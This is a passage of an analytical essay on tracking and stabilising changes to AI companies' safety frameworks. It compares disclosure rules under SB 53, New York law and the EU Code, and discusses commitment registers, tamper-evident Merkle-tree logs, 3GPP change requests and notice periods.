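> If a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by 5 percentage points, we will not release it without extra safeguards. An outside auditor will check our tests every year and publish the result.

Version 2 has only this:

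> If a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by 20 percentage points, we will not release it without extra safeguards.

The developer's explanation reads: "We updated our biological threshold to reflect new research and simplified our oversight."

The company's next model raises a novice's chance by 12 points. If the company released it without the safeguards, it would break version 1 of its framework, and therefore SB 53, but would comply with version 2 of the framework.

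| | What the public learns | What the regulator learns | Is the weakening forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The new text and the explanation, within 30 days | The same as the public | No, if the framework still covers the required subjects |
| New York, from 2027 | The same as in California | The same, unless the new office requires more | No, but the framework must cover those subjects in detail |
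| EU Code | A summary, if one is necessary | The full text and a changelog, within five business days of approval | Not automatically, but the company must justify the new threshold |

A Californian who reads only version 2 learns that the threshold is 20 points but not that it used to be 5. The developer's explanation doesn't mention that an auditor used to check the tests. Both state laws require the framework to describe the use of outside assessors, so the developer can't omit the subject. In California, a sentence like "We consult outside experts where appropriate" might be enough.

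The AI Office would be better placed to object, because it would have both versions and could ask why a risk that was unacceptable at 5 points is now acceptable at 19. Its case on the audit would be weaker, since the Code calls for outside assurance of a company's risk management only "as appropriate".

Europeans can read the version the company must publish for California, and the AI Office can check it against the changelog. But the rules don't guarantee the public both the old text and a list of what changed.

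### When a law refers to a text that can change

The company in the example avoids a violation by changing its framework first. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but the law doesn't specify which version. In standards, a citation without a date is called an *undated reference* and normally means the latest edition. Undated references keep a law current without new legislation, but they also let whoever writes the cited document change what the law requires. Under SB 53, the developer being regulated writes that document.

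A dated reference avoids this problem. The EU uses dated references for *harmonised standards*, which give companies a recognised way to meet the general requirements of a law:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a detailed standard.
2. If it accepts the result, it lists that edition in the EU's Official Journal.
3. Authorities then presume that a company following that edition meets the legal requirements it covers.
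4. If the standards bodies publish a new edition, companies that follow it don't get this presumption until the Commission lists it too. The Commission can set a date when the old edition stops counting.

If a committee dropped an audit clause from a new edition, the change would not affect the presumption until the Commission accepted it. Known mistakes can also stay in force until the Commission accepts a correction.

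This system was not yet working for AI at the end of 2025. The Commission had listed no harmonised standards under the AI Act, and the first draft, on quality management, had gone out for public comment that October. The standards the Commission had requested also covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier safety frameworks. Until a suitable harmonised standard exists, the AI Act lets providers of the most capable models rely on the Code.

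The Code can change too. Its lead drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates only in very rare cases.

Under SB 53, California can let developers follow a federal incident reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. If the federal rule changes and no longer meets that standard, the state must withdraw its permission. SB 53 sets no comparable minimum for a company's safety framework.

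### Zhu's proposed duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a more modest rule, under which developers could still weaken their frameworks but would have to list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. For the invented revision, the list could be two lines long:

> Biological threshold: raised from 5 to 20 percentage points (weaker).
> Annual outside audit with published results: removed (weaker).

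Zhu's figures suggest that a duty to justify changes may not be enough. By the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, compared with 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but the figures give no sign that it helped.

The most obvious objection is cost, and the legal risk could cost more than writing the list. Writing it should be cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue, since its staff already have both versions and know why they made many of the changes. Even the list for Anthropic's largest revision, with 86 material changes, would take only a few pages. But if every omission were a separate violation, lawyers might include every trivial edit to be safe, and readers would struggle to find the important entries. An exception for honest mistakes,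 like the one SB 53 has for misleading statements, would reduce the pressure to list everything.

Zhu acknowledges that companies might also comply in form only, by publishing a redline without flagging the changes that matter. But Zhu also argues that a redline "satisfies the duty mechanically", which is hard to reconcile with requiring companies to state the direction of a change. Most readers could work out what it means when a redline shows that 5 became 20, but they would have had more trouble with Google DeepMind's switch to "historical rates".

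A company asked to say whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment could still label a weakening as a clarification. Printing the old and new wording side by side would let readers check the label, and a regulator could examine a sample of the entries.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that developers might promise less in the first place. A company that has to publicise every commitment it weakens has a reason to write vague ones, such as "we take appropriate measures", which it may never need to weaken. SB 53 already creates a stronger incentive to be vague, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise but is unlikely to be fined over a vague one.

 

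A company could also keep its more ambitious promises outside the document the law covers. Anthropic already keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal one. A duty that applied only to the legal document might not cover changes to the voluntary policy, which is the one most people read.

Rules on what a framework must contain would make it harder for developers to replace specific commitments with vague ones. New York's requirement for detail may help, and the Code requires risk thresholds for the main systemic risks to be "measurable". The invented company could still try to justify moving its threshold from 5 points to 20, but it would have much more trouble replacing the number with "appropriate measures".

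## Methods for tracking commitments and holding them stable

A list of material changes, such as the one Zhu proposes, covers a single revision. To trace a promise over several years, a reader would have to go through every list and work out which entries concern that promise. A register of commitments would put that history in one place. The body that writes mobile-phone standards has worked in a similar way for more than twenty years.

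### A register of commitments

A register has one record for each commitment. The record contains:

- a permanent number, which nobody reuses
- the current text and the document it appears in
- the strength, scope and threshold
- who is responsible, who learns the result, and what happens if the commitment isn't met
- every earlier wording, with its date
- the commitment that replaced it, if there is one

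Suppose a company that makes a voice assistant has this in section 4 of its policy:

> We will not train our models on recordings of anyone under 16, and an outside auditor will check this every year.

Version 2 splits the sentence between two sections:

> Section 4: We will not train our models on recordings of anyone under 16.
>
> Section 11: An outside auditor will check our security every year.

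Version 3 has no section 4. On the same day, a new line appears in the company's family guide, which the marketing department maintains:

> We don't train our models on recordings from child accounts.

A register would follow the promise like this:

| Commitment | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-12: ban with audit | In force | Split into V-31 and V-32 | Closed |
| V-31: ban | – | Covers anyone under 16 | In the family guide; covers child accounts only |
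| V-32: audit | – | Covers security, not training data | Unchanged |

A program that compares versions 1 and 2 would mark half a sentence as deleted from section 4 and a sentence about an auditor as added to section 11. The auditor no longer has to check the training data, but a reader could easily miss this and assume the text had only moved. Between versions 2 and 3 the program would find only a deletion, because the family guide is a separate file. The guide's promise applies only to child accounts, so it no longer protects a twelve-year-old who talks to her parents' assistant, though a reader who thought to open the guide could mistake it for the old promise.

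The full record for V-31 would make these losses visible:

```
Number:       V-31
Text:         "We don't train our models on recordings
              from child accounts."
Location:     family guide (before: policy, section 4)
Strength:     firm, as before
Scope:        child accounts (before: all recordings)
Threshold:    under 16, by the age on the account
Responsible:  marketing (before: privacy team)
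Disclosure:   none
Consequence:  none stated
History:      split from V-12 in version 2;
              moved out of the policy in version 3
Successor:    none
```

A program can't fill in all of this, because somebody has to decide whether the line in the guide continues the old ban. The company might argue that the old ban ended and the line is a new promise. Zhu's public coding sheet comes close to a register for AI safety frameworks, but its numbers apply to one revision at a time. For example, ANT-1-001 belongs to Anthropic's move from version 1.0 to 2.0, and ANT-2-014 to the move from 2.2 to 3.0. A reader following one promise through all nine versions would still have to connect the rows.

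### Proving which text was public

An old wording in a register is weak evidence if the company can deny having published it. Web archives help because they keep copies that the company doesn't control, though they only have a page if they copied it while it was online. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, but Zhu couldn't retrieve three other versions known to exist.

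A *fingerprint*, or hash, shows whether two copies of a file are identical. SHA-256, a common method, gives every file a 64-character fingerprint. ConductAtlas (2026), the site that summarises companies' terms, publishes a fingerprint for each version it saves. The fingerprint for OpenAI's safety page began with 29a3d40e on 28 May 2026 and with 1ad18787 on 2 June, so the page had changed in between.

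The fingerprint doesn't show how much changed. The same page's fingerprint changed again in September, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) attributes the difference to a "Load more" button that hid some of the links. A fingerprint also has no date. If a company keeps both the file and its fingerprint on its own website, it can replace them together. Someone else therefore has to record the fingerprint at the time, in a place where nobody can alter the record without being detected.

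### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Web security already has such records. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to the bank's website. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked could issue a certificate to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs in which anyone can spot a suspicious certificate. The logs are append-only, meaning the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones undetected.

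A log of policy texts could work the same way. Each entry would contain a document's name, version number, date and fingerprint. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the *root*, is left. This structure is a *Merkle tree*:

```
                root
              /      \
           AB          CD
          /  \        /  \
         A    B      C    D
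         |    |      |    |
entry    1    2      3    4
```

Changing any entry would change the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, so a reader who saves that short string can later use it to check whether any part of the log has changed.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, set out two things an operator must be able to prove: that a given entry is still there, and that today's log is consistent with the log people saw earlier. Suppose a log like this had existed in February 2025, when Meta published version 1.1 of its safety framework, and that entry 3 recorded the file. A reader who had saved the file could ask for an *inclusion proof*:

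1. She computes the file's fingerprint, rebuilds entry 3 from it and hashes the entry to get C.
2. The operator sends her D and AB.
3. She hashes C with D to get CD, then AB with CD to get a root.
4. If her root matches the signed one, entry 3 is in the log.

To prove that an entry is in a log of four entries, the operator must supply two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash, so a log of a million entries requires about 20 (Cox, 2019, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*). If the operator can't supply the proof for an entry it has promised to include, the IETF's July 2021 draft of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* treats that as evidence against the operator.

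By April the log has eight entries, and the reader wants to know whether the first four are still the same. She asks for a *consistency proof*:

1. She takes the root she saved in February, which covers entries 1 to 4.
2. The operator sends her one hash that covers entries 5 to 8.
3. She hashes the two together and compares the result with the new signed root.

If the operator had altered or deleted entry 3, the results wouldn't match. Logs of less convenient sizes need a few more hashes, but the number still grows only with each doubling of the log's size.

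In late March 2025, Meta's version 1.1 had different text. If someone had logged that file as entry 6, the log would have contained two fingerprints under one version number, and anyone could have seen that Meta had replaced the file. To hide the replacement, the log's operator would have had to remove entry 3, and the consistency proof would then have failed. The programming language Go already has a SHA-256 log of this kind, which lets a programmer's computer detect a package whose contents have changed under the same version number.

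A log can't show that its entries are true. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unwatched log to a shop's security cameras, which may record a theft that nobody notices because nobody looks at the footage. Anyone could submit a forged policy under Meta's name unless the log required Meta's signature. The operator could also show one version of the log to the company and another to everyone else, and each version would pass its own consistency proofs. Tomescu and colleagues' *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* calls this problem unavoidable in this setting. Readers can detect it by comparing the roots they received. The operator signs every root, so two different roots for the same number of entries make the misbehaviour undeniable, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* points out.

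The largest gap is that nobody has to log AI policies. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to reject certificates that weren't in a log, which would force certificate authorities to submit them. No software rejects an unlogged safety framework, so a regulator or a large customer would have to require logging.

### Change requests in mobile-phone standards

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the standards for mobile networks, including 4G and 5G. After it approves a specification, any technical change needs a *change request*. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the European edition of 3GPP's rules, sets out the procedure:

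1. A member fills in a form with the reason for the change and the consequences if 3GPP rejects it, and attaches the affected pages with every edit marked.
2. A working group discusses the request and may ask for revisions, each of which gets its own number.
3. A higher-level meeting, the plenary, approves, rejects or postpones the whole request.
4. Staff add the approved changes to a new version of the specification, with a new version number.

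Rejected change requests also stay in a public database, and nobody may reuse their numbers. For each approved request, the database lists the resulting version, according to 3GPP's *Change Requests*.

A change request combines a redline with a reason, but it doesn't have to state whether a protection became stronger or weaker. Members choose from five categories, one of which covers both adding and deleting a feature. The form has a field for what will go wrong if the change is rejected, but none for what anyone will lose if it passes. Some answers are very short. 3GPP's *Editorial clarification of version numbering system, upgrade to Rel-7* (2004) gives the consequence of rejection as "No rules for Release 7."

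Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Revision Is the Evidence*, collected the requests that 3GPP approved from 2008 to mid-2025. They could process 198,553 and classed 26,932 as relevant to security. In one request from 2009, the equipment maker ZTE proposed that networks set certain message counters to zero before a step in securing a phone's connection. The working group's list of documents calls the request "Partial Security Context Lifetime", while the specification's change history calls it "Partial native EPS security context NAS COUNT value". A search for one title would miss the other, but the request's permanent numbers connect them. The rule later passed into the 5G standard, a different document with different clause numbers.

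Dong and colleagues linked each version of a clause to the one that replaced it, including about 9,000 links from 4G to 5G. The average clause history had 16 versions and the longest had 118. They then built a test of 1,240 questions, such as which version of a clause applied on a given date, for an AI system that follows these links. The system got 75% exactly right, compared with 67% for the best alternative, a much larger model. In longer reports, 6.2% of its claims lacked support, compared with 9.4%. Many of the questions came from the same set of links, which favoured the system, but it also scored higher, 69% to 57%, on 150 questions that experts wrote without seeing the links.

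In another test, which bears more directly on registers, they gave a model the same records in different arrangements. It answered 52% of the questions correctly when the records were in no order, 60% when they were sorted by date, and 73% when they were grouped into the history of each clause, showing which text had replaced which.

Dong and colleagues also tried the system on 14 security weaknesses that were reported in change requests and later confirmed by researchers in commercial phones or networks. It found the right request for 12 and correctly explained 11 of them. The forms for the two it missed contained little security vocabulary. It couldn't explain the twelfth because the harm arose in a second specification, and no request connected the two specifications. A register that left out such connections would have the same limitation.

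Those 14 cases also show how far practice can lag behind a well-maintained standard. Yi Chen and colleagues, who collected the cases in 2022, could still document the typical weakness in deployed systems at least 5.6 years after 3GPP corrected the standard. Six of the 14 weaknesses were still present in tests in 2021.

### Watching policies from outside

AI developers don't file change requests, so outsiders have to find the changes themselves. The Midas Project, which noticed that Anthropic's White House commitments had disappeared, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, in its AI Policy Watchtower. Open Terms Archive, an open-source project, records successive versions of online services' terms. In 2021, Ryan Amos and colleagues gathered more than a million privacy policies from the Internet Archive to study how they had changed.

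Monitoring programs can raise false alarms. When OpenAI's safety page changed in June 2026, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed three sentences "about feedback mechanisms and testing procedures". Those sentences were still there, word for word. Only a notice for browsers that can't play video had disappeared. The remaining text had moved up, and the program apparently compared each sentence with the wrong one. ConductAtlas rated the change as minor, but someone who read only the list of removals would have thought OpenAI had dropped two safety practices.

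Zhu used other people's trackers to find candidate versions but never as the only evidence that a version existed. This division of labour seems sensible because a monitor can check hundreds of pages a day, and a person can then decide whether an edit belongs in the register.

### Making a commitment harder to drop

A company's commitment can disappear even when every monitor can see the change. Several methods make this less likely, but each can also preserve a rule that was wrong from the start.

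The simplest method is a notice period. Before 3GPP withdraws a function, it has to post a public notice that names the affected specifications, the date of the decision and the group that will receive comments. ETSI's text also bars members from including a withdrawal in a general package of "enhancements and improvements", where outsiders might overlook it. Like the Model Context Protocol's year of notice, this rule covers functions, so softening one protective sentence might not trigger it. A notice period also keeps a harmful rule in force until the period ends, though an exception for errors reduces this problem. 3GPP accepts corrections of serious mistakes even after it freezes a set of specifications, and 11.8% of the clause versions that Dong and colleagues studied were corrections to frozen texts. But a publisher that decides for itself what counts as an error could weaken a commitment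 and call the change a correction.

Independent approval means that people who didn't write a change decide whether to accept it. In 3GPP, the plenary makes the final decision on what a working group has agreed, although the same companies can take part in both. Approval can delay good corrections as well as bad ones. For example, the committee that approves IETF standards held up the correction to the 1997 cookie rule for more than two years.

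A publisher can also mark the place where it has deleted a rule. In an invented example in 3GPP's *TR 21.801 V18.0.0* (2024), the deleted clause 11.2 becomes "11.2 (Void)", and a clause added later on another subject must take a new number. Keeping the marker does little harm if the rule was wrong, because the rule itself is gone.

The marker can be uninformative, though. 3GPP prefers to delete a clause's title along with its text, so readers can't tell what the clause contained. Some void clauses never contained anything, because 3GPP also uses them to keep the numbering of parallel versions aligned. Its rules used to require keeping the old title, but a 3GPP change request to the 2004 edition made this optional. The request listed inconsistent use of "VOID" as the consequence of rejecting the change. A better marker would keep the title and add the version that removed the rule, the reason,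 and the number of any replacement.

A stricter rule lets a publisher replace a protection only with one that works at least as well. Anthropic applied this test in 2024 to temporary substitutes for its ASL-3 safeguards. A similar rule would have exposed the missing two-step verification when SLSA restored its source-code requirements. But the test gives the wrong result if the old protection did harm. The usual substitute for IPv6's Authentication Header, for instance, doesn't check packet addresses, so a strict reading would have kept the header mandatory even though it fails behind many home routers. The rule therefore needs an exception, such as letting the publisher drop a protection after publishing evidence that it didn't work.

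Expiry dates work the opposite way, because a text lapses unless someone renews it. The IETF uses them for drafts. Laurie's May 2021 draft of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* is marked "Expires 14 November 2021", and a newer draft appeared in July. Expiry is the easiest way to remove a mistaken rule, since nobody has to argue for its removal. This also makes it a poor fit for protective commitments, which would disappear whenever the publisher did nothing.

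Automatic expiry would suit exceptions better than commitments. For instance, OpenAI's exemptions for particular customers could end after a year unless the company publicly renewed them. If the underlying rule were wrong, the company would have to renew the exemptions each year, and a long run of renewals would be a good reason to change the rule.
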